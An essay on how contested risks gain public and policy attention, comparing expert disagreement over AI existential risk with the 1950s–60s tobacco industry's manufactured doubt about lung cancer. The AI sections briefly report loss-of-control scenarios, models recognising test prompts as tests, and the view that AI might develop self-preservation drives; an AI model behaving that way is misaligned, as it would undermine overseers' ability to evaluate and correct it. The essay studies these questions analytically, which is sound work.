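# Getting AI risk onto the public agenda when experts disagree

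## How issues reach the public agenda, and how far AI experts disagree

Warnings about a new technology or a common product usually start with a few specialists, such as chemists, doctors or engineers, who come to believe it is dangerous and tell journalists and officials. The specialists are often still arguing when the public first hears the warning, and the public either takes up the concern or ignores it. Some of these warnings proved right, some proved wrong, and some were forgotten before anyone could tell.

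Artificial intelligence (AI) is a current case of a risk that experts disagree about. Some prominent researchers think advanced AI is an existential risk, meaning that it could cause human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, and in May 2023 many of them signed a one-sentence public statement about it. Other equally prominent researchers dismiss the idea. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) gives the two extremes as Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who puts it at effectively zero. Can public concern about a risk grow, and last long enough for governments to act, while experts disagree this much?

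Public debate about AI risk tends to conflate four questions: whether an AI catastrophe could happen at all, how probable it is, when dangerous systems would arrive, and what anyone should do in the meantime. Researchers who disagree on one of these often agree on another.

### Whether a catastrophe could happen

Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, and it is now the nearest thing to an official statement of expert opinion. Its first edition (2025) discussed the most extreme outcomes under the heading of loss of control, which means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. According to the report, some experts consider this implausible, some consider it likely, and others see it as a risk of modest likelihood that deserves attention because the stakes are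 so high.

For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 100 experts, including a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. Experts still disagree, and Bengio and colleagues explain more fully why. Some experts find outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The report traces the dispute to three forecasts: what future systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use those abilities against human control, and where people will deploy them. Loss of control requires all three to go badly. Two researchers can therefore agree on what an experiment shows but disagree about the risk, because one of them expects, for example, that nobody will give such a system access to a power grid.

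Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of the time showed early signs of the abilities relevant to loss of control, but at levels too low for it to occur. They used evidence published before December 2025. AI has become much more capable since, but the evidence on risk has not kept pace. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, still rates the support for loss-of-control scenarios as weak. It attributes this to immature testing methods and explicitly warns against reading it as a finding of low risk. The two reviews differ even on what researchers have already observed. Bengio and colleagues write that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests, an ability called situational awareness, while the October review lists situational awareness as highly contested.

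Field's survey suggests that a difference in outlook underlies experts' differing forecasts. He asked 111 people with training or professional experience in machine learning, two-thirds of them academics, how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off a system that behaves badly, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. Respondents in the other saw AI as a potentially uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive for self-preservation even if nobody built one in.

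Yet 77% of the whole sample (78% in Field's abstract) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 43% also called those risks overstated, at least about a fifth of the sample held both views. The two are consistent, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to look into it.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. He asked respondents how well they knew a handful of terms from the safety literature, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that intelligent agents will pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in operation, whatever their main goal is. Only 21% knew this term well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which does not match the detailed results.) Respondents who knew the term were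 less inclined to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Worry may also lead people to read the literature, rather than the reverse. Field also gave each respondent one of four short passages, two of which warned about AI, and views barely changed whichever passage they read. One short text is a weak test, but the result is some evidence against the idea that sceptics simply have not heard the arguments. The response rate was about 10%, and the safety researchers came mostly from the fellowship that funded the work, so the survey is better evidence that the two outlooks exist than of how many people hold each.

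### How likely it is

The most quoted numbers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In the autumn of 2023, it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at one of six leading venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the answers of the 2,778 who took part. Each respondent received one of three wordings of the question about extinction, chosen at random. The median answer was 5% when the question asked how probable it is that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was also 5% when the question added a limit of 100 years, and 10% when it gave human inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

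That is backwards, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe of that kind cannot be more probable than one from AI advances in general. The respondents were guessing, and the wording of the question affected their guesses. Their guesses also varied widely, with the middle half of the answers to the first wording spanning 19 percentage points. The respondents did not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists, since about 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those people still gave at least a 5% chance to something as bad as extinction.

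Newspapers put the 5% figure in their headlines, and objections followed. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), said he had read the questions and declined to take part. Some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, and he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Other critics pointed to the group's funders, some of whom promote effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that focuses heavily on AI risk.

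Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation did not mention risk, that 95% of those who answered a first question finished the survey, and that respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought gave the same median as the whole sample, 5%. These points answer fairly well the suspicion that worried people were overrepresented. They are a weaker answer to Dietterich's complaint that few respondents had done any careful analysis, and he could even cite the matching medians as support. Grace argues only that the figures, though rough, refute the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

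Later studies report very different figures, largely because they define "catastrophe" differently. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a Delphi study, in which experts rate a list of items, read one another's anonymous reasons and then rate again. In late 2025 its 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, assuming governments and companies add no new safeguards. But a loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey run in May and June 2026, used a far higher threshold, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Its experts answered once assuming that AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and once assuming that it matches or surpasses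 the best humans by 2030.

| Estimate from | Outcome | By | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | No date | Median 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues, late 2025 | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable social harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | Over 10% of humanity killed by an AI-related catastrophe | 2030 | Median 0.08% (slow progress), 1% (rapid) |
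| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | The same | 2100 | Median 2% (slow), 10% (rapid) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, mid-2026 | One AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Median 62% |

A journalist could report either 0.08% or 21.5% from this table as the experts' estimate of AI catastrophe by 2030, and either report would be accurate in a sense. The gap between the two numbers doesn't necessarily mean that the experts who gave them disagree.

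How likely researchers think a risk is also differs from how much priority they give it. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, dislike surveys that ask for forecasts and say that AI Impacts framed its questions in a way that undermines its findings. In the summer of 2024, they asked AI researchers around the world to say in their own words what one thing most worried them about AI. Of the 4,260 people in the final sample, 3,718 wrote something. About 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named alignment and control, the problem of keeping AI systems in line with human intentions. Malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs were all named more often, though none by more than 11%.

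The two camps have since disagreed over method. AI Impacts puts the response rate of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey at 4%, compared with 15% for its own, while O'Donovan and colleagues put theirs at 7.6%. The 7.6% figure matches the number of people who started the questionnaire, and the 4% figure matches the number whose answers were analysed. The camps have less to disagree about on substance, because someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance may well worry most about misinformation, which is already here.

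### When, and what to do about it

Experts' forecasts of AI timelines vary widely with the wording of the question and from one survey to the next. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation would be fully automatable. Although the two events sound nearly the same, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the forecast in the previous survey, conducted little more than a year before.

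Some researchers doubt that current methods will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI with the full range of human abilities. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 AAAI members in which 76% thought that scaling up the methods then in use was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In their own sample, 51% called AGI inevitable and 24% disagreed. In Field's sample, 42% agreed that AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about.

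Experts' views on how dangerous AI is depend partly on how fast they expect it to progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the same experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was five times higher under rapid progress than under slow progress. Much of the apparent dispute over how dangerous AI is may therefore be a dispute over how soon it will be very capable, and that part will resolve itself with time.

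Experts agree most about what to do, as long as the question is general. Seventy per cent of the AI Impacts respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Only 17% of Field's respondents agreed that safety work often slows progress and wastes time. The experts in the Delphi study assigned the main responsibility for nearly every risk to governments and developers of general-purpose AI. But respondents were split when Grace and colleagues asked what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future: 35% chose slower, 38% faster and 27% the current speed.

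### Who counts as an expert

All of these figures depend on whom the researchers asked. AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at six technical venues, and Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected in Scientific American that the list left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. O'Donovan and colleagues included anyone who had posted a paper in certain AI categories on a preprint server, which brought in scientists who only use AI and social scientists who study it. Field accepted people with a year of professional experience. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting other subjects.

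The choice of experts matters because the groups differ. The safety researchers in Field's sample (only about ten people) averaged 1.6 on a five-point scale of agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated, while people from industry averaged 3.6. Safety researchers have studied the question, but many of them chose the field because they were already worried. Engineers know how the systems work, but Grace and colleagues caution that skill in building AI doesn't prove skill in forecasting it, and many engineers' salaries depend on the technology. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, so no profession has a record of being right about one. Critics can always answer a newspaper report that "experts" are worried, or that they are not, by saying it asked the wrong experts.

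### Concern, salience and the three agendas

The founding study of how issues reach the public dates from the 1968 American presidential campaign. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw, who taught journalism at the University of North Carolina, interviewed 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, reasoning that they would be the most open to what the campaign told them. They asked each voter which two or three things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also measured how much space and prominence the newspapers, magazines and television bulletins serving the town gave each issue. The issues ranked in nearly the same order in the news as in the voters' answers, with a correlation of about 0.97.

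The study covered one town, a few weeks and a handful of broad issues, and a correlation cannot show whether news coverage shaped readers' concerns. Editors may simply have known what their readers cared about. In the early 1980s Shanto Iyengar and colleagues partly filled this gap by showing people television news that they had altered to carry more stories on a chosen problem. After a week, the viewers ranked that problem as more important than they had before. News coverage is fairly poor at changing which side people take on an issue, and much better at changing which issues they think are up for debate.

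This work distinguishes three agendas. The media agenda is the set of issues that news outlets cover, the public agenda is the set that people think are important, and the policy agenda is the set that officials are working on. An issue can be high on one agenda and absent from another. A ministry may regulate a chemical that most voters have never heard of, and newspapers may cover a scare for a month without officials acting on it.

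Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked, while salience is how high they rank it among their priorities. Pollsters measure concern with questions such as "How worried are you about X?", which don't require respondents to weigh X against other issues. They measure salience with open questions such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", where naming X means leaving out something else. Concern can be very widespread even when salience is close to zero. Surveys of AI researchers show the same gap. Many respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey gave extinction a probability that would alarm people in any other industry, but hardly any respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey ranked it first.

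### Why attention comes and goes

Public attention is hard to win because it is limited. The sociologists Stephen Hilgartner and Charles Bosk centred their 1988 account of social problems on this limit. Newspapers have a fixed number of pages, legislative committees have a fixed number of hours, and citizens can worry about only so much beyond job and family. Problems compete for this attention, and the harm a problem does is only one factor in whether it gets any. Drama and novelty help, and people lose interest in a story they have heard many times. An issue can therefore lose public attention even though nobody has refuted the warning, solved the problem or changed their mind about it.

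In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described the typical course of such an issue, which he called the issue-attention cycle, with the environment as his main example. In the first, pre-problem stage, conditions may already be bad and specialists are alarmed, but the public is not. In the second, some event or publication alarms the public, but people are cheerfully confident that society can fix the problem if it tries. In the third, they realise what the fix would cost, and that some of them benefit from the arrangements that cause the problem. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged or bored, or feel threatened by the remedy. In the last, post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional bursts of attention, though the agencies and laws created during the period of enthusiasm often keep working.

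Downs thought the cycle was most likely when most people do not suffer from the problem themselves, when its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and when the subject does not stay exciting for long. His essay did not test the idea systematically, and many issues skip a stage or return later. The cycle is most useful as a reminder that intense public alarm is usually followed by a decline, and that what often matters is what people managed to build before then.

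The political scientist John Kingdon studied how issues reach the government's agenda. In the late 1970s he carried out 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, and in his 1984 book he described three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials come to see some condition as a problem they should address. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often for years and often before anyone has a use for them. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government and the national mood. Occasionally all three meet for a short period, which Kingdon called a policy window. People with a proposal ready, whom he called policy entrepreneurs, can then get it adopted. The window closes when attention moves on, when an official leaves, or when some action makes people feel they have dealt with the matter. Kingdon's account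 offers some encouragement to anyone with a disputed warning, because it requires them to have a proposal but doesn't require experts to agree.

Sudden events open many of these windows. In a 1997 book comparing earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, Thomas Birkland defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and becomes known to the public and officials at almost the same time. He found that the size of a disaster did not by itself determine the response. Where experts and advocates were already organised, as with earthquakes, they used the event to press for changes. Without such a community, the event tended to lead to little beyond emergency relief.

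An existential risk fits this pattern badly, because the event itself would come too late for anyone to learn from it. Advocates have to rely on smaller incidents, and people who doubt the larger risk can accept that an incident happened without accepting it as evidence of that risk. Experts also disagree about how well small incidents work as warnings. Some forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expected warning events to lead to protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

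### Honest doubt and useful doubt

Disagreement among experts is normal in any young science, and it is useful to anyone who would lose money or power if governments acted on a warning. Manufactured doubt is an organised effort by such a party to delay action by making the evidence look less settled than it is. The party doesn't have to win the scientific argument as long as the argument appears to continue.

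Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risk, draws a broader distinction that also covers people with no industry behind them. He separates intellectual scepticism, which people voice to understand a question better and which science needs, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for some other purpose. The obvious purpose is profit, and large companies are now building the most advanced AI. Baum also suggests that researchers who play down talk of superhuman machines may partly be protecting their field's reputation, because AI research has been through several cycles of grand promises followed by funding cuts, known as AI winters.

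People can express sincere doubt and self-interested doubt in the same words. A scientist who says that the evidence for loss of control is weak may be honestly summarizing the October 2026 review, and a lobbyist may quote the scientist the next day for his own reasons. One person can also have both motives and not know which is stronger. Funding is only a clue to motive, since people also take money from those who already agree with them.

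Baum's distinction is about doubt, but raising an alarm can serve an ulterior purpose just as well. Critics of the AI Impacts survey tried to explain its questions by who funded it, and van Erven called vague talk of extinction a "smokescreen" that draws attention away from present harms. Such suspicions are usually settled by a private record, such as a memorandum, a contract or a set of payments, which outsiders tend to see only years later, if a court or a journalist obtains it.

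## Smoking and lung cancer, 1950–1969: how an industry manufactured doubt

The fullest private record of this kind comes from the American cigarette companies. Lawsuits and whistleblowers have exposed millions of pages of their internal papers, so historians can compare what the companies told the public about lung cancer with what their own chemists were telling them at the time. Many scientists outside the companies also doubted at first that cigarettes caused the disease, often for good reasons, and the companies built their campaign on that doubt.

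### The evidence

Lung cancer was rare in 1900. In England and Wales, recorded deaths from it rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors thought they were merely getting better at diagnosing it, while others suspected traffic fumes, tarred roads or cigarettes. For *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill (1950) had patients interviewed in 20 London hospitals. Each patient with lung cancer was matched with a patient without cancer of the same sex and about the same age, normally in the same hospital. Of the 649 men with lung cancer, only 2 had never smoked regularly, compared with 27 of the 649 men without it. Because almost all the men smoked, the difference was easier to see in how much they smoked. Among the smokers, 26% of those with lung cancer had smoked the equivalent of at least 25 cigarettes a day, compared with 13.5% of those without it.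 Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham had just published a similar comparison from the United States, in which 1.3% of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers, compared with 14.6% of other male patients.

Studies like these ask people about their past habits, which sick people may remember differently from healthy ones. Doll and Hill therefore wrote to Britain's doctors, asked the roughly 40,000 who replied how much they smoked, and then tracked who died and from what cause. Burney (1959), the Surgeon General and the American government's chief spokesman on health, set out the results. Non-smokers died of lung cancer at a rate of 7 per 100,000, light smokers at 47, moderate smokers at 86 and heavy smokers at 166. Doctors who had quit had a lower risk than those who still smoked, and the risk was lowest for those who had quit at least ten years before.

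The finding that alarmed the public came from a 1953 laboratory experiment, in which Wynder, Graham and Adele Croninger painted tar from cigarette smoke onto the shaved backs of mice and the mice developed tumours. The Stanford historian Robert Proctor recounts in *The history of the discovery of the cigarette–lung cancer link* that Life magazine gave the experiment several pages, Time quoted Graham as calling the case proved "beyond any doubt", and tobacco shares plunged. The Argentine researcher Angel Roffo had already produced tumours on rabbits with tobacco tar in 1931. German health officials took up his work, but he published mainly in German and Spanish, and probably few American readers had heard of him. The 1953 experiment became a focusing event largely because mass-circulation magazines reported it in the tobacco companies' biggest market.

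### The honest doubters

All the evidence from human beings was statistical. A British Medical Journal editorial, *Cigarettes and cancer* (1950), accepted that any proof would have to be statistical too, but many doctors did not accept this. In *The Policy Response to the Smoking and Lung Cancer Connection*, Virginia Berridge (2006) quotes three reasons for their resistance that Doll later gave a parliamentary committee. First, male doctors smoked as much as other men and found it hard to think of tobacco as a serious threat. Second, hardly anyone had used such methods on a non-infectious disease. Third, doctors had learned to judge causes by Koch's postulates, a set of rules for identifying the germ behind an infection, so they took lung cancer in non-smokers as evidence that smoking could not be the cause.

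Professional statisticians had better objections. *Skepticism, Statistical Methods, and the Cigarette* (Parascandola, 2004) found that many senior statisticians had technically sophisticated doubts about the early studies. Joseph Berkson of the Mayo Clinic, for example, worried about how the follow-up studies had recruited their subjects. If smokers who were already ill had joined more readily than non-smokers who were ill, the smokers in the studies would have died at a higher rate even if tobacco were harmless.

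The most eminent critic was Ronald Fisher, who had done more than anyone to develop the randomised experiment. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958), he argued that when two things occur together, the first may cause the second, the second may cause the first, or something else may cause both. An experimenter can rule out the last two by assigning the treatment at random. But no one could forbid a thousand teenagers to smoke and force another thousand to smoke thirty cigarettes a day. Fisher said that nineteen investigations had confirmed Doll and Hill's result, but all had repeated the same kind of observation, so none could rule out the other two explanations.

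Fisher thought the most likely explanation was a common cause, with genes the obvious candidate, that made the same people prone to both smoking and lung cancer. He also suggested that the slight inflammation that precedes a tumour might make people want to smoke. His best evidence came from Doll and Hill's own data. They had asked patients whether they inhaled, and fewer of those with lung cancer said yes, which is odd if smoke in the lungs causes the disease. They left the question out when they surveyed the doctors, who would surely have known whether they inhaled. Berridge explains in a footnote that researchers later found that all cigarette smokers inhale, whether they notice it or not. Fisher also pointed out that lung cancer was rising faster in men, although smoking had increased more among women. That comparison was premature, because the disease takes decades to develop, and women's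 death rates later climbed steeply.

Fisher's reputation has suffered because he advised the research committee that British tobacco manufacturers set up in 1956, but Berridge gives a fuller account of his motives. He criticised Doll and Hill only after an article in the British Medical Journal had called for a publicity campaign against smoking, and he disliked such campaigns on libertarian grounds. He thought it rational for a man to give up cigarettes as insurance against a danger he couldn't measure, but wrong to use public money to "plant fear in the minds of perhaps a hundred million smokers" without certain knowledge that they had something to fear. He had intellectual and political objections as well as a connection with the industry, but the validity of his arguments about randomisation doesn't depend on which mattered most to him.

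In *The Significance of Selection in Prospective Investigations*, Korteweg (1956) agreed that nobody would ever prove mathematically that smoking causes lung cancer. But he thought action was justified once there were strong signs that smoking was an important cause and it had become highly improbable that something else was the main one. Fisher and Korteweg were looking at much the same data but disagreed about how sure a government must be before it warns people.

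### Cornfield's reply

In 1959 Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, and five colleagues went through the critics' objections one by one. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) explains their answer to Berkson's objection that the follow-up studies might have recruited too many sick smokers. If they had, those smokers would have died early, and the gap between smokers and non-smokers would then have narrowed. Instead, the link between smoking and lung cancer was stronger later in the follow-up than earlier.

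The hidden common cause was harder to deal with, because Fisher did not have to say what it was. Cornfield's answer was to work out how common it would need to be. Suppose that smoking does nothing, and that some factor X multiplies a person's risk of lung cancer by r. If a share p of smokers and a smaller share q of non-smokers have X, then smokers will appear to run a risk greater than that of non-smokers by a ratio of

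(1 + p(r − 1)) / (1 + q(r − 1)).

This ratio cannot exceed p/q, however large r is. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so to explain the difference, X would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Even if every smoker had X, at most 11% of non-smokers could have it. X would also have to raise the risk at least ninefold by itself.

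Even a very strong factor can fall short of this. If 90% of smokers but only 10% of non-smokers carried a gene that multiplied the risk by ten, smokers would have 4.8 times the risk of non-smokers, about half the ratio the studies had found. If the gene multiplied the risk by a thousand, the ratio would still be only 8.9. The observed ratio for heavy smokers was about 60, so to explain it, the gene would have to be at least 60 times as common among them as among non-smokers.

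This doesn't prove that there is no such gene. But critics could no longer dismiss the association just by suggesting an unknown factor, as Milo Schield notes in an editorial on the result. They had to argue for one that was strong enough, and nobody could name a candidate. The doctors who had given up smoking were another problem for Fisher, because quitting doesn't change anyone's genes. He could have replied that people who manage to quit are genetically different from those who don't, but he would then have needed to explain why their risk kept falling over the years. Zwahlen concedes that Cornfield and his colleagues could not truly refute every objection. But they showed that each rival explanation fitted the evidence much worse than the simple explanation that smoking causes lung cancer.

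### What the companies did

On 14 December 1953 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies, all except Liggett, met at the Plaza Hotel in Manhattan to plan a response to the mouse experiment. According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, a review from 2024, their adviser John Hill, who ran the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton, persuaded them to support science rather than shun it, and to amplify the scientists who were already sceptical. A document from his firm's files stated the aim: "There is only one problem—confidence, and how to establish it".

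The first result of the industry's campaign was an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", which ran in 448 newspapers in January 1954 and reached an estimated 43 million people. In it, the companies said they believed their products were not harmful to health. They cited "distinguished authorities" who saw no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, though some of these authorities had acknowledged that the theory might have merit and had asked only for more research. The companies also promised to pay for that research and to cooperate with public health officials.

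To keep the promise, the companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. They chose Clarence Cook Little, a geneticist who had once run the country's main cancer charity, as its scientific director. They hired his deputy from the sugar industry, where he had been the first scientific director of a foundation set up in 1943 to pay for favourable research, as *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* relates. The companies picked the committee's scientific advisers themselves and included nobody known to think that cigarettes caused disease. Little testified in 1960 that the committee had paid for no studies of tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. It paid for no epidemiology either. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by the committee's successor, most believed that smoking caused serious disease, but only one in six said their own work had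 anything to do with smoking and health.

The grants gave the companies respectable colleagues and let them say that research was under way. Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing conflicts of interest* that the whole programme depended on such ties between the industry and universities, and that the resulting controversy held back regulation. The best-known doubters tended to come from outside medicine. One of them, the mathematician Theodore Sterling, titled a 1978 paper "Does Smoking Kill Workers or Working Kill Smokers?", according to *Fake News*, an online history of disinformation.

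Fisher had also asked for more research, but he named two studies, one on inhaling and one on genes, and said what result would count against him. The companies' request had no end point. Little wrote in 1957 that the industry would keep supporting research until someone proved or disproved the charges by direct experiment. As Fisher had explained, experiments on people were out of the question, and Little dismissed experiments on animals as relevant only to animals, so no finding could have satisfied him.

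Meanwhile, the companies' own scientists were reaching the opposite conclusion. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at RJ Reynolds, reviewed the published work for his superiors and reported that the clinical studies tended to confirm the link. By the early 1960s his colleague Alan Rodgman was calling the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" and the evidence on the other side "scant". In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist toured laboratories in the United States and Canada, including some of the industry's own, and reported that all but one of the people he met believed smoking causes lung cancer. Proctor describes secret animal tests that American Tobacco paid for in the summer of 1953 to find out whether the tobacco or the cigarette paper was responsible, and which showed that it was the tobacco. Because the company told no one, Fisher was still publicly mentioning cigarette paper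 five years later as one of the explanations that people could dream up.

This kind of secrecy distinguishes manufactured doubt from ordinary doubt better than the companies' public statements do, because a sceptic who wants to know the answer publishes a test that goes against him. In an internal memo from 1969, Brown & Williamson described its business in the words "Doubt is our product", which Medical Xpress quotes in *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says* (2007). The company recommended doubt as the best way to compete with the facts already in the public's mind. Other industries have since copied the approach, including oil companies facing the science of climate change.

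Journalists in the 1950s could not have known any of this. A 1998 settlement closed the industry's research bodies, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades and ordered them to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the first corrections appeared in newspapers and on television in November 2017, as *Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults* reports.

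### What people believed and what they smoked

In January 1954, the month of the Frank Statement, Gallup asked Americans whether cigarette smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer, and 41% said yes. The share rose to about half in 1960, roughly seven in ten by the end of the decade, and 92% in 1999. Doctors were not much more convinced than the public. Proctor cites a 1960 poll in which only a third of American doctors agreed that cigarettes should count as "a major cause of lung cancer", while 43% still smoked regularly.

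Smokers who agreed that smoking was harmful did not necessarily worry about their own risk. A 1959 poll for Philip Morris found that many smokers thought cigarettes were bad for them, but few were much concerned about it. In a 1970 study for RJ Reynolds, 68% of smokers either agreed that smoking in moderation was safe or said they did not know. *Are Smokers Adequately Informed* (Cummings, 2004) describes a similar pattern in later surveys, in which people recognise the risks of smoking but often don't think they are in particular danger. Many also wrongly believe that a filter or a low-tar brand protects them. The companies had encouraged that belief since the 1950s, when filter cigarettes gave worried smokers an alternative to quitting.

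These polls have been important in court, where smokers' lawyers use them to show that the public did not know the dangers of smoking. The companies have told juries both that everyone had always known the dangers and that the science was still unsettled. History News Network calls these claims the twin pillars of the industry's defence. They are hard to reconcile, but each protects a company against a different accusation.

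Cigarette sales per person fell in 1953 but soon recovered. Total American sales kept growing until 1982, when they peaked at about 630 billion cigarettes. Proctor takes this as a sign that the campaign worked, though part of the growth came from a growing population, and sales per adult peaked in 1963.

The turning point in policy came the following January, when the Public Health Service published *Smoking and Health*, usually known as the Surgeon General's report. Burney's successor, Luther Terry, chose the panel with unusual care. He let medical bodies and the companies' lobby, the Tobacco Institute, strike names off the list of candidates, and he excluded anyone who had already taken a public position. The ten experts chosen reviewed 29 studies that looked back at patients' habits and seven that followed people forward. They judged the evidence by criteria stated in advance, such as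 the strength of an association and its consistency across studies. They concluded that cigarettes cause cancer of the lung and larynx in men but, as *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* describes, found the evidence insufficient for cancer of the bladder and oesophagus. The selection process and the panel's restraint made it hard for the companies to claim that the panel was biased or would blame tobacco for anything.

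Proctor calls the report a scientific anticlimax, since in his view the evidence had settled the matter by the end of the 1950s. But it gave Congress grounds to act. A 1965 law required every packet to carry the warning "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". The law also benefited the companies. The word "may" was weaker than the committee's conclusion, the law for several years stopped states and federal regulators from requiring warnings in advertisements, and the label later helped the companies argue that anyone who smoked had accepted the risk.

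### How much delay the campaign caused

It is hard to say how much sooner governments would have acted without the Plaza meeting, partly because historians disagree about when scientists reached agreement. The historian Colin Talley and his colleagues hold that a legitimate scientific controversy lasted until 1964. Brandt has testified that scientists agreed by the mid-1950s and that only the companies continued the dispute after that. Berridge points out that neither side was fully independent. Brandt was testifying against the industry, and two of the scholars in Talley's group had worked for the industry's law firms, though they later withdrew their support for its legal position.

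Britain offers a rough comparison. British manufacturers did not run a publicity campaign like the American one, and some of them disapproved of that campaign. They preferred to work with the government, giving it £250,000 for research and sending their own statistician to dispute Doll and Hill's figures. Yet British ministers were also slow to act. Tobacco brought in 16% of central government revenue in 1950. In 1954 Iain Macleod, the health minister, told Parliament that there was a connection between smoking and lung cancer, but he promised no action and chain-smoked through the press conference. Harold Macmillan, then chancellor, wrote in his diary in 1956 that if people really believed smoking gave them cancer, "it's the end of the Budget". Other ministers thought the state should not advise adults about their personal habits.

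On Berridge's account, things changed in Britain when people with a plan appeared. Hill had advised Doll to keep out of politics, and for most of the 1950s almost no one was pressing for specific measures. In 1962 the Royal College of Physicians published a report recommending measures that included higher taxes and limits on advertising, and hired a public relations consultant to promote it. Britain took cigarette commercials off television in 1965, six years before the United States, but did not put warnings on packets until 1971, five years after the United States did. A government could evidently be slow to act even without an American-style campaign. The comparison isn't clean, though, because British companies also disputed the science, in committee rooms instead of newspapers.

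Addiction kept smokers from quitting even when they already believed smoking was harmful. In 1953 one tobacco company's research director remarked how fortunate it was for the companies that smoking was, for their customers, "a habit they can't break". But information did make some difference. In 1967 American regulators ruled that stations carrying cigarette commercials must also give airtime to the case against smoking. Cigarette sales per adult fell in each of the next three years, then rose again after the commercials and most of the opposing messages went off the air in 1971. This evidence is suggestive at best, because other things, including taxes, were also changing.

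In 1973 the Tobacco Institute also had market researchers test the effect of a film it was showing around the country, including in high schools. According to Proctor, the share of viewers who agreed that smoking causes lung cancer fell from 74.9% before the screening to 57.1% after it. That is a large drop for one film, but the researchers asked straight after the screening, when a film's effect is greatest, and belief was rising in the country as a whole.

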